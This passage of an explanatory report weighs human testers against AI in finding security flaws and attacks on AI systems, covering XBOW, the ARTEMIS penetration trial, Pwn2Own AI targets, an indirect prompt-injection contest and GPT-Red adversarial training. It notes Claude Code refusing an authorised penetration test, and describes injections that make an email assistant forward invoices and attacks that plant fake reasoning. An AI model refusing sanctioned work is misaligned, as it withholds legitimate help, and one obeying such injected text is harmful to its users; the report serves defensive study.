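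Most of these reports were unconfirmed, so the researchers also checked whether the scans had found 21 flaws that other people had since disclosed in that version. A typical scan found one, and the ten scans together found four. One more reached the language model, which rejected it every time. The other 16 never reached the model, because no rule picked them out or a filter removed them, so more scans would not have found them. In this small sample, repeating the scan caught most of the flaws that the model missed in a typical scan, but the software that people had built around the model caused more of the misses.

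Repetition seems to have helped less in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), in which a security company ran five identical scans with each of several models. Of the 158 flaws that a model found and the company's own scanner had already reported, 134 (85%) appeared in all five of that model's scans. Only 14% of the models' additional reports appeared in all five, and half appeared in just one. Some of those additional reports may be false, so their variety is not clearly an advantage.

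### The claim that models share blind spots

Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, argues in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (2026) that repeated runs of one model add little, because even a hundred produce variations of a single kind. She also argues that companies relying on the same few models inherit the same blind spots. A proper check, she writes, needs "a different model, a different method or a different mind".

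Two of those three remedies don't require a person, so this claim is weaker than her title. She supports the title mainly with HackerOne's payments to researchers, which exceeded $47 million in the first half of 2026, over 25% more than a year earlier. The payments show that companies still want outside reports, but many of the people who earned them probably used AI tools. Sprague gives no measurement of the blind spots.

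*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 265 real changes to software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Each change had introduced a security flaw or failed to remove one. Each model reviewed every change once and earned credit only if it explained the cause of the flaw. The best model found 78% of the flaws, the best three combined found 90%, and all eight combined found 91%. No model found the other 23 flaws. If the models had failed independently, the expected number of flaws missed by all eight would have been about 0.05.

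One missed flaw was in curl, where a change could leave the program holding the address of memory it had already released. All eight models commented on the right file, but four described a memory leak and the three from OpenAI described a logic error. In 68% of all misses, the model likewise reported something in a relevant file but gave the wrong explanation.

However, eight people would also miss the same flaws more often than if their misses were independent, because some flaws are harder for any reviewer to find. Yang and colleagues say that difficulty, strict marking, errors by the model that did the marking, or shared training data could each explain the result. They did not test any people. The projects had accepted all 265 changes, so anyone who reviewed them at the time had missed the flaws too, but the test could not have included any flaw caught in review.

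The study gives some support to "a different method". Anthropic's security-review software, running on Claude Opus 5.5, found six of the flaws that all eight models, including Opus, had missed. It did so by reporting far more suspected flaws. Each of the six successful reports listed at least 14, and somebody would have to check them. A second ordinary run might also have found some of the six flaws.

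Models could also share a focus because of how people choose and check the models' work. Logic errors made up 13 of the 23 flaws that no model found, and the models generally did better on memory errors. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) quotes Anthropic researchers who concentrated on memory corruption because they could confirm it "with relative ease". If several developers reward their models for finding flaws that a program can easily confirm, those models may overlook the same kinds of flaw even when the developers share no code or data.

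### Errors outside security

Researchers have measured shared errors more thoroughly on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while picking among the wrong answers at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if different companies had built them. If that also holds for attacks, mixing models will add less variety as models improve.

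Random guessing is a poor stand-in for people, though, because people also fall for tempting wrong answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) at least gives a human figure for comparison. Three models from different companies forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3.

This difference in correlation greatly affects how much averaging helps. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts leaves a share *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n* of one forecaster's error variance. Averaging therefore removes at most 23% of the variance for any number of models with a correlation of 0.77, but about 78% for fifty people with a correlation of 0.2. However, the people in the earlier research answered different questions. Finding flaws also differs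 from averaging forecasts, because one success is enough even if many other attempts fail.

### Building variety into machines

Developers can try to vary their automated attackers, most simply by using several models. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) tested 24 combinations of model and supporting software, running each twice on a real program whose flaws were not yet public. Together, the 48 runs found 265 confirmed security flaws, coincidentally the same number as in the code-review test. The best combination found 160 of them (60%), and 38 (14%) were found by only one model.

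The 60% came from two runs and the total from 48, so the gap reflects both the change of models and the extra runs. The 265 flaws include only those that at least one model found, so the total can't show what all the models missed. But the final list of security flaws and ordinary bugs included 65 that none of the 48 runs had reported.

In the Pillow study, changing models added almost nothing beyond rerunning the same one. One scan with GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, covered 78% of what the larger GPT-5.5 reported, about the same as the overlap between two GPT-5 mini scans (79%). Ten GPT-5 mini scans covered at least 97% of the reports from each of three newer OpenAI models. But all these models came from one company and judged the same preselected places in the code, which left them little room to differ.

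Changing the prompt can help if it gives the model new information. When Galea Curmi and Wilde gave models a map of how the program's functions call each other, the models reported fewer passwords written to log files and more ways to make the server send requests to the wrong place. Rewording the prompt alone may help less. Kim and colleagues cite research in which a model's answers remained similar despite changes to the prompts and to the randomness of its output.

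Copies of one model can behave very differently. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), GPT-4o mini took 98 different routes in 100 attacks on the same system. But different routes can lead to the same weakness, so this doesn't show that later attacks revealed anything new.

Training an attacker model can reduce the variety of its attacks. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker and a defender against each other and rewarded the attacker only for success. He measured variety by converting each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculating the average distance between attacks with the same goal. In three separate experiments, the attacks kept only 61% to 63% of their original spread after 24 rounds of attacker training. Meanwhile, the attacker's success rate per attempt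 against a fixed defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points, so a developer watching only that rate would have thought testing was improving.

In two of the three experiments, variety rose at first and fell later, so the length of training matters. Tava also used one defender in each experiment, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many. His results therefore support measuring variety throughout training, but they don't show that training against varied opponents fails.

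*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a more direct remedy. A language model writes many different goals, and training then rewards the attacker for successful attacks that differ from its earlier ones. The paper reports considerably more varied attacks than previous methods produced. Padmakumar and colleagues, who trained attackers without such a reward, found that an untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of their best trained attackers. Among the trained attackers, however, the more successful ones also produced more varied attacks.

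These studies compare machines with other machines, and they mostly measure differences between texts, even though two attacks can look quite different and exploit the same weakness. The nearest comparison with people concerns creative tasks. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett in which language models' answers resembled each other much more than people's did. Whether the same is true of attacks is unknown.

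### People and agents on the same network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) gives the best direct evidence on overlap, though it concerns conventional flaws. Ten professionals each spent up to ten hours attacking a university's live network. They found between 3 and 13 flaws each, and 49 different flaws in total. Most of the professionals found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people. Supporters of crowds would predict this pattern, but it would also appear if people simply started in different places on a large network.

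The researchers gave several AI agents the same task, including ARTEMIS, which they had built themselves. Eight of the ten people found a way to take control of Windows computers through a remote-access page. ARTEMIS missed it because it had trouble with graphical interfaces, and it moved on after reporting lesser problems with the page. But ARTEMIS also broke into an old server that none of the people managed to break into. The server's encryption was so outdated that modern browsers couldn't open its login page, and the people gave up. ARTEMIS connected from the command line and set its tool to ignore the security warning.

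So the people also shared a blind spot, which came from their browsers. The agent's came from its tools too, and better control of graphical interfaces may already have removed it. The study shows that people and agents missed different flaws in late 2025, but it doesn't show whether ten people found a wider range of flaws than ten copies of ARTEMIS would have, because the researchers ran only two versions of it.

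### When the crowd uses the same models

A crowd loses some of its advantage if its members all ask the same model for ideas. Linux kernel developers think this is already happening. Linus Torvalds complained in May 2026 of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*. Greg Kroah-Hartman wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that separate groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to fix it. The project now tells anyone who finds a bug with AI help to treat it as public, because several researchers often find the same bug on the same day (Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*).

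Part of the duplication may come from volume. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau as saying that the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day, and that duplicates, which had never happened before, now arrived daily. Three reports form three pairs that could match, while 50, roughly a week's reports at the new rate, form 1,225, so duplicates would have become far more common even if the new reporters had been as varied as the old ones.

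The kernel's developers could separate the two effects by comparing the share of matching pairs among reports made with AI and among those made without it, but their published remarks don't include that comparison. Still, same-day matches in such a large program suggest that the tools are leading people to the same places. If so, a bounty with 1,000 participants may have far fewer than 1,000 independent testers, and the company can't tell how many without asking participants which tools they used.

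### People set the goals, machines search

Many people in this debate favour having humans decide what to test and what counts as a failure, while machines write and try the attacks. This split should preserve variety where a model would choose a narrow range of targets, and avoid paying people for repetitive work.

The network study offers some support. The researchers gave ARTEMIS hints of varying detail about four flaws that people had found and the agent had missed. It found each flaw with at least one kind of hint, though it found one of them only with the most detailed. The researchers concluded that the agent had more trouble recognising a promising weakness than exploiting it. But they knew where the flaws were when they wrote the hints. A person directing an agent at a new product has to guess, so such guidance would probably help less than it did in the experiment.

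General guidance also helped in the study by Galea Curmi and Wilde. Detailed instructions on what to look for and how to avoid false reports raised the average number of security flaws found per run from 30.5 to 71.5 for GLM-5.1, a mid-range model. The average for GPT-5.5, a stronger model, rose only from 80 to 86.5. Each model had only two runs, so the exact gains are uncertain, but stronger models may need less of this help.

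Setting goals may not remain a human job either. The 2024 work on varied attacks found that a language model could easily write them. But even a long, varied list can leave out a harm its author never considered, and a measure of variety won't reveal the omission. People outside the company could add to the list without writing any attacks.

Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* that automation should improve testers' skills and leave important decisions to them. For example, a tool might generate variations on an expert's attack or introduce new testers to disturbing material gradually. Their argument rests on an analogy with content moderation, where automated filters sometimes gave moderators more work by flagging harmless posts. They report no experiment on attackers, so it's unclear whether teams that work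 this way find more flaws.

The Crucible records can't settle this, because players chose whether to combine manual work with scripts. A company could randomly assign testers to work alone or with an automated attacker, and also run the attacker by itself on the same budget. It should count the distinct flaws each group finds collectively, since a tool that makes every tester more productive could still make the group's findings less varied.

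## Do people still have an edge on the software around the model?

To read other people's conversations with the email assistant, an attacker may not need to trick the model, because the missing ownership check on the mail server is enough. Accounts, stored chats and a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that are in effect the model itself) are all kept on ordinary servers. A conventional flaw there can expose them even if the model firmly refuses harmful requests. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's Greg Brockman describes AI agents breaking into OpenAI's research systems and another company's live systems, partly with leaked passwords.

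Automated discovery has moved fastest on conventional flaws, probably because they are the easiest to confirm. If a tester says she can run her own code on a server, a program can check whether the code ran. But in many of the biggest finds of 2026, people and models worked together, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

### XBOW's rise on HackerOne

XBOW, a program built by a start-up of the same name, tests websites for flaws. In 2025 the company entered it in public and private bounties on HackerOne, with no inside knowledge of the targets. It became the first program to top the platform's US ranking, and by August it was first in the world, according to XBOW (2025).

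XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the outcomes of nearly 1,060 reports.

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged but not resolved | 303 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting a decision | 158 |

The organisations had decided on 886 of these reports and accepted 433, or 49%, about twice HackerOne's average of 25%. Most of the duplicates were presumably real flaws too. XBOW also writes that programme owners confirmed every submission, but that can't be right if 245 were marked informative or not applicable. It says many of the informative reports concerned kinds of flaw that a programme's rules excluded.

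Most of the 303 triaged reports went to disclosure programmes, which typically pay nothing. Skilled bounty hunters have less reason to search there, so XBOW probably faced weaker competition for those flaws than for the ones that earned money.

The program found the flaws without human help, but people built a scoring system to pick promising websites out of hundreds of thousands, and corrected the software's interpretation of the bounties' rules by hand. One bounty still expelled XBOW for breaking a ban on automatic scanners. The company's security team also reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne required.

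People also wrote many of the checks that kept false reports down. For example, when XBOW reported that it could plant a script in a web page, a separate browser opened the page to test whether the script ran. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a professor who works on XBOW, told an audience "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability", according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*.

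The ranking rewards total output, and XBOW can scan thousands of websites at once, so its first place shows that a program can do a very large amount of competent work, but not that it would beat a strong human tester on one difficult target. Some of its finds were still serious, including a previously unknown flaw in a remote-access product from the security company Palo Alto Networks that affected more than 2,000 machines.

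### Professionals and agents on one network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, the university trial of ten professionals and the agent ARTEMIS, also measured accuracy and cost. Researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Gray Swan paid each professional $2,000 to search the network of about 8,000 machines. They scored each finding for severity and technical difficulty, and ranked the testers by total score.

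| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid | Rank out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked professional | 13 | 13 (100%) | 1 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 9 (82%) | 2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 (55%) | 7 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 (57%) | 11 |
| Lowest-ranked professional | 3 | 3 (100%) | 13 |
| CyAgent, a research agent, with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 (80%) | 15 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. That result doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, since the agent would have come second on severity alone and third on difficulty alone. Both versions ran on models from 2025, so an agent built today would probably do better.

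People raised far fewer false alarms. The professionals submitted 71 findings, of which 69 were valid. In one false report, ARTEMIS reported a successful login with a default password because the server returned a success code. The server had rejected the password and sent the agent back to the login page, which anyone looking at a screen would have noticed.

The researchers compare ARTEMIS's cost of $18 an hour with $60 for a professional. But the $18 version came seventh, and five of its 11 findings were false. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as a professional. Over the ten hours that counted, the $59 version cost about $66 per valid finding and the $18 version about $30. At $60 an hour, the ten professionals would have averaged $87. The agents' costs leave out the researcher who watched each session and could stop it.

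ARTEMIS and the professionals also worked differently. When ARTEMIS found a promising lead, it started a helper agent to investigate while it kept searching, with up to eight helpers running at once. One professional noted a vulnerable server that others reported, but never went back to it. But the best professionals used a flaw to get deeper into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report what it had and move on.

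The software around a model mattered as much as the model did. GPT-5 beat five professionals when it ran inside ARTEMIS and two when it ran inside Codex, but it came last when it ran inside CyAgent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, refused the task, although ARTEMIS used the same model without a refusal. People wrote all of this software, so ARTEMIS's second place partly reflects their knowledge of how to organise a penetration test.

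The trial was shorter than an ordinary penetration test, which lasts one to two weeks. More time might have helped the people who were investigating in more depth, or the agents, which don't get tired. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions that they would normally have blocked. Ten people and two versions of ARTEMIS were also too few for meaningful statistical tests.

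### What Mythos and its rivals have found

Later models found flaws on a much larger scale. *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, by the security company Sophos, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview discovered thousands of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and browsers. Sophos also tested older models on one of its own networks. Starting from a single ordinary account, the models found ways to gain critical levels of access, and they did preparatory work in hours that normally takes days.

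A count in the "thousands" is large enough to show that automated discovery works on heavily tested software. But it doesn't show how much checking people did or how many of the flaws mattered, and both can greatly affect what the count means. When curl's team checked 45 claimed vulnerabilities from an Anthropic service, it confirmed only five.

Anthropic and OpenAI first gave their strongest security models to selected researchers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet*. OpenAI's scheme paired the model GPT-5.5-Cyber with dozens of engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits. In the first week, they found hundreds of bugs, proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 issues across 19 open-source projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026).

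OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) explains that engineers review the model's findings before the projects' volunteers see them. Models could already produce findings faster than volunteers could read them, so much of the engineers' value came from judging which ones were worth sending. This takes skill, but it differs from the creative searching that defenders of human testers usually have in mind.

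### Who found the PHP flaws

People played a larger part in the most important find of 2026. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, released a fix for several flaws in the language itself. An attacker could use them to run code on a web server or read parts of its memory, which might contain other users' passwords and access keys. *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026) reports that every version from the previous decade had at least one of the flaws.

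In *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, Sabin (2026) called the PHP flaw one of AI's most consequential security discoveries so far. Calif, a security firm that joined OpenAI's scheme in the summer of 2026, gives a more complicated history in *php2shell* (2026). Its researcher Stefan Esser had found a related PHP flaw in 2004. In 2020 someone reported that PHP didn't clean up properly when it ran out of memory. Auditors noticed the same problem in 2024, but it stayed unfixed because nobody proved that an attacker could exploit it.

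Calif didn't expect to find anything critical, because "every lab" had already examined PHP with AI. Its researchers asked a model questions that drew on Esser's old work, and within days they had the first pieces of an attack on WordPress, the website software. The researchers then looked for better variants and found two that worked reliably. The model was GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* update of October 2026. PHP's maintainers led work on the fix.

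Wiz, another security company, found the flaws independently. Tzadik and colleagues at Wiz say that proving the danger took a chain of steps near the limit of what people could practically manage. An attack had to combine several flaws and fit the memory layout of each target, which took a lot of trial and error. With AI models, they built working attacks on several applications in hours.

People had noticed part of the problem six years earlier but could not show that it mattered. Models then did much of the laborious work of proving the suspicion, though at Calif, at least, people also supplied it. That looks like a clear case of human insight directing a machine, since earlier AI audits of the same code had apparently missed the flaws.

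But GPT-5.6 Sol may also have been better than the models used in those audits. Two companies independently reached flaws that had gone unproven since 2020, which suggests better models were at least part of the reason. To find out how much Calif's questions contributed, someone would have to run the same model on the old code several times with the questions and several times without.

### OpenAI's security sprints

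OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a sprint in which the company also used its models on its own systems. The sprint involved more than 250 employees and covered over 100 service areas. Agents scanned code, grouped duplicate findings, tried to reproduce flaws in isolated copies of the software and wrote all the repairs. People wrote the severity criteria, spot-checked the agents' ratings and reviewed changes with serious consequences.

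The agents' early severity ratings were too broad and changed with the wording of the instructions. OpenAI paused sending findings to its engineers until the agents got better at spotting duplicates, which made up 37% of findings. The agents reproduced 19.5% of findings on running software. After that step, the false-positive rate was 0.81%.

The 0.81% false-positive rate is impressive, but it applies only to findings that had passed a demanding test. Some of the findings that failed the test were real. OpenAI had trouble setting up copies of some services, and at first it couldn't always tell whether a flaw didn't exist or the test hadn't run properly. The rate also doesn't account for flaws that the agents never suspected.

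A company testing its own software can give its agents the source code, while an outside bounty hunter usually has to work out what the code does from how the website behaves. Outside testers should therefore be less useful for finding flaws that are visible in the code, and have more to contribute where a problem appears only when someone uses the product in an unexpected way.

OpenAI says it is bringing researchers from the security firm Cathedral into its next sprint for their different expertise and approaches. The plan shows that the company still expects people to add something to its models' work, but the published figures all come from the earlier sprint and don't count outsiders' findings separately. OpenAI could measure the outsiders' contribution by running its agents on the same systems first and then counting what Cathedral's researchers find.

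### AI products at Pwn2Own

At the Pwn2Own contest, researchers win prizes for using unreported flaws to break into widely used products. Its Berlin event added a category for AI software in 2025. The first entries exposed a critical memory flaw in the database Redis and a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which lets isolated programs use the company's AI chips.

Pwn2Own Berlin offered 13 AI targets in May 2026, and contestants attempted ten. The table gives the results for nine, from Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026). A repeat is a flaw that someone had already found.

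| Target | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Coding agent | Five teams: three new successes, one repeat, one failure |
| Claude Code | Coding agent | Four teams, two of them with repeats |
| Cursor | Coding agent | Two attempts, both successful |
| Nvidia Container Toolkit | Connects isolated programs to AI chips | Three attempts, two successful |
| Nvidia Megatron Bridge | Converts models between formats | Four teams, the last with a repeat |
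| LM Studio | Runs models on a user's computer | Two teams found flaws, one withdrew |
| Ollama | Runs models on a user's own machine | One team found two flaws, one already known |
| Chroma | Stores data for AI applications | One team broke in remotely |
| Oracle Autonomous AI Database | Stores data for AI applications | One attempt, which failed |

Contestants won just under $1.3 million across all categories. The largest prizes went to attacks on operating systems, browsers and software that runs virtual machines. Among the AI targets, attacks on Nvidia's products and on the programs that run models earned the most.

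The surrounding software matters because someone who breaks Ollama, for example, may get control of the whole machine, while a jailbreak would only change what the model writes. The flaws in the three coding agents were closer to integration flaws. Trend Micro traces them to developer tools too powerful to hand to an agent, and to agents that ask users to approve risks those users may not be able to judge.

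Every team the Trend Micro researcher spoke to had used language models. Nearly all used them to write the paper that must accompany an entry. Many used a coding agent to look for bugs, and some used models to build the attack. They all reported a high rate of false findings during the search. In his own tests, the researcher found that an agent relied on fairly simple text searches but read code much faster than he could. He thinks this speed was the main benefit, and that the software around a model may matter more than the model.

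We therefore can't use the contest to judge whether people are better than models, because it no longer seems to have contestants who work without them. It does show that skilled people with ordinary AI tools can break leading AI products. None of the contestants the researcher spoke to reported using Mythos. Three of the ten successful attacks on coding agents used a flaw that someone had already found, even though the teams were competing for money and had good reason to look for something original.

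### What rising bounty payments show

Sprague argues that bounty payments would be falling if AI were replacing researchers, but HackerOne's rose by more than 25% in a year, to over $47 million for the first half of 2026.

The total paid out probably rose because there were more reports, not because each one earned more. HackerOne's figures for March 2026 show roughly 75% more valid reports than a year earlier. If March was typical of the half-year, the average payment per valid report fell by more than a quarter (1.25 divided by 1.75 is 0.71). This is a rough estimate, since some valid reports go to programmes that pay nothing, but it is what one would expect if AI had made flaws easier to find.

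Sprague acknowledges that easy findings now pay less and says the researchers who are pulling ahead do work that models can't. Her figures would look the same if those researchers were simply better at using models. XBOW's place at the top of the ranking also shows that a program can have a strong record on HackerOne. The total could therefore include rewards paid to companies that run automated testers as well as to people working by hand.

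The total also doesn't show what most participants earn. About 420 researchers took part in Sophos's bounty in 2025, and it paid out $59,400, an average of $141 each. Its average monthly reward hadn't changed since 2024, so the growth at HackerOne may not reflect bounties in general.

HackerOne could test Sprague's claim by asking people how they had used AI, then using its own records to compare payments for flaws found with and without AI, grouped by kind and severity. People might understate their use of AI to protect their reputation, but even a rough comparison would be more informative than the total.

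### Flaws in business logic

Sprague expects people to keep finding flaws in business logic, where the software does what its programmers wrote but breaks a rule the business cares about. Suppose the email assistant lets a company's staff share an inbox, and someone who has left the company can still read it. Nothing crashes and no strange code runs. This is a flaw only because former employees aren't supposed to read the mail, and that rule may appear nowhere in the program.

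This makes business-logic flaws harder for machines to find and confirm. XBOW's browser can check whether a planted script ran without any information about the website's owner, but a check for the shared inbox has to include the rule about former employees. Most of the kinds of flaw XBOW lists from its HackerOne campaign, such as database attacks and exposed passwords, have a clear technical sign. The list doesn't include business-logic flaws, though it isn't complete.

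But models were trained on a great deal of text about how companies work, and have probably learned that former employees shouldn't read company mail. Other rules are in manuals, contracts and help pages, which a company can give to an agent along with the code. People are most likely to have an advantage with unusual, unwritten rules, though an outside bounty hunter may not know those either.

There is little direct evidence on how well models find such flaws. The closest evidence concerns authorisation, the rules about who may see or do what. Michael Skelton of Bugcrowd, quoted by Sophos, says that in many programmes people find one way around an authorisation check and then use AI to look for the same weakness across the rest of a customer's systems. Flaws that once took years to find can now surface within hours or days. By this account, a person still has the first idea, but AI helps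 them find many more flaws with it. Skelton gives no figures, and Bugcrowd sells access to human testers.

In the university trial, one of the flaws that ARTEMIS found only with hints was a mail server that let anyone send properly signed university email without logging in. A low level of hints was enough, but general information or just the machine's name wasn't.

A company can give such hints itself by writing down its rules. For example, if the rule is that people lose access to a shared inbox on the day they leave, an agent with two test accounts can check it after every update. The company then needs people mainly to find rules missing from the list. A bounty hunter who finds one gives the company both a flaw to fix and a new test.

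## Does finding more flaws make an AI system safer?

A flaw report makes an AI system safer only once the company acts on it, and how much the fix helps depends on the kind of flaw. The table compares likely fixes for the three flaws in the hypothetical email assistant.

| Flaw | Fix | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The server doesn't check who owns a mailbox | Add the check | Nothing through this hole, however often he tries |
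| Hidden instructions make the assistant forward an invoice | Make the customer confirm any message to a new address | Mislead the assistant, but not send the invoice unless the customer approves |
| A reworded request produces a fraudulent letter | Retrain the model or filter its answers | Get the letter, but less often |

The confirmation step works whatever the model does, because ordinary software enforces it. It also stops injections nobody has thought of yet, if they rely on sending mail to a new address. But it is less convenient, and a customer who sees many such requests may approve one without reading it. Dziemian and colleagues concluded from their contest on indirect prompt injection that developers need more protections like this, which limit what an agent can do and keep outside text from steering it.

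Retraining and filtering only change a probability, so their value depends on how many attempts an attacker can make.

### Why successes kept rising in the contest

The rate of discovery in an ordinary bug bounty falls over time, roughly as *t*^−0.4 in the HackerOne records. But in the late-2025 injection contest, successful attacks rose in proportion to attempts on both the strongest and weakest models, with no sign of slowing after 8,648 successes.

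The contest didn't test what happens after a repair, so it doesn't show that fixing models is futile. The organisers also counted successes more generously than a bounty programme counts flaws. They removed exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, but counted an attack with one word changed as a new success. A bounty programme would probably have closed many of these as duplicates.

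For example, 63 of the successful attacks were near copies of the simulation template. If a single round of retraining stopped all 63, they would count as one flaw under HackerOne's rule about a single fix. To find out how many separate weaknesses the successful attacks exploited, a developer would have to train a model on some of those attacks and see whether the others still worked.

### What a lower success rate buys

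Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate in that contest, at 0.5% per attempt. The table applies the formula for repeated attempts to this rate and to rates ten times higher and ten times lower, assuming that attempts are independent.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Almost 100% |
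| 0.5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 5% | 39% |

If an attack's success rate is cut to a tenth, the attacker must make ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This helps a lot if each attempt costs money or risks exposing the attacker, but only a little if the attacker can send a thousand emails for free.

The contest results show roughly how far real attempts are from being independent. Competitors made about 12,000 attempts on Opus across 37 scenarios, an average of 324 per scenario. If they had spread their attempts evenly and each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. Uneven effort may explain part of the gap, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others. If so, the average rate overstates the danger in the hard scenarios and understates it in the easy ones.

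Attackers also reuse successful attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues re-ran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models each had first beaten, at least half worked again. On Opus, an attack that has worked once is therefore roughly a hundred times as likely to work as an average attempt. An attacker with his own account on the email assistant could make a thousand attempts in private and send his victim only the message that worked, so the victim's account would show no run of failures.

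Blocking a reusable attack can prevent far more harm than the attack's share of successful attempts suggests. This is a reason to look for such attacks even in a model with a low average attack success rate.

### GPT-5.6 and the attacks it trained on

OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. When Wallace and colleagues then ran GPT-Red on the recreated contest scenarios, its average success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%, lower than against any of the older models. They tested the model without the other safeguards OpenAI adds to its products, so the same attacks should work less often on a finished product.

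The training seems to have taught GPT-5.6 to resist more than the attacks it was trained on. Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of one set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back whole sets of tasks, and all tasks in which an agent writes software. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of the attacks, depending on the test. A substantial share of the strongest attacks still worked, although grading errors and ambiguous cases account for some of the model's failures.

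The improvement was largest for attacks that plant fake reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from GPT-Red. In a smaller experiment that gives better evidence of cause, models trained against an attacker that kept learning became more robust than models trained against a fixed one.

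The main weakness of the below-4% result is that OpenAI tested the model with the attacker that had helped train it. GPT-5.6 may have learned to resist GPT-Red's methods, and an attacker with other methods might do better. GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack that OpenAI replayed from the contest, but people had written those attacks against other models. Nasr and colleagues showed that testing with a fixed set of old attacks can be badly misleading. Wallace and colleagues themselves describe robustness as "far from solved".

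Outside tests are a partial check. FAR.AI's toolkit found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but resisting jailbreaks is different from resisting prompt injections. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, human attackers had their lowest success rate, 0.3% of attempts, against a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI probably trained that model in a similar way, and if so, the training also helps against human attackers. The 0.3% and the under-4% figure aren't comparable because the attackers and scenarios were different.

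Fake reasoning was an especially good attack to train against because so many people had found it that criminals very probably would have too. The case for fixing a flaw that only one person would ever have noticed is less clear.

### Rescorla's doubt

Security researchers were arguing about such flaws two decades ago. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla compared the effects of reporting a new flaw in a widely used program with the effects of keeping quiet about it.

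If a researcher reports a flaw she has found, the company publishes a fix. Attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement and attack everyone who hasn't installed the fix yet. This public phase causes damage *C*_pub. If she keeps quiet and an attacker finds the flaw, he first exploits it in secret, causing extra damage *C*_priv. Someone eventually notices, and the public phase follows. If nobody else ever finds the flaw, her silence causes no damage.

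Let *p* be the chance that an attacker finds the same flaw. Reporting it reduces the expected damage only if

*p* × (*C*_priv + *C*_pub) > *C*_pub

If the secret phase would cost $1 million and the public phase $4 million, *p* must be above 80%. Rescorla thought the real chance was usually very small. He examined flaws published between 1997 and 2002 and found little evidence that programs were running out of them. In the best case, half of a program's flaws would be gone after about two and a half years, but the records were also consistent with no decline. If a program has an almost endless supply of flaws, two people who search it will rarely find the same one.

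Rescorla also considered the opposite possibility, that attackers eventually find every flaw. Even then, most people would prefer a loss in the future to the same loss today. He calculated that if future losses count for 3% less with each year of delay, reporting a flaw is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker would be at least about 12% more damaging than discovery by a researcher.

The argument depends heavily on *p*, which Rescorla inferred from the pattern in the records rather than by counting flaws that people had found twice. When a critic wrote on a mailing list that, in his experience, people tended to find the same bugs, Rescorla replied that how often this happened was "certainly an open question".

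### Evidence from Microsoft and OpenBSD

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment (2005) examined the 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited outside finders between 2002 and 2004. At least two people had independently reported 14 of them, or 7.7%, before Microsoft released a fix. The true rate was probably higher, since Microsoft may not have credited everyone and the count stops when the fix comes out.

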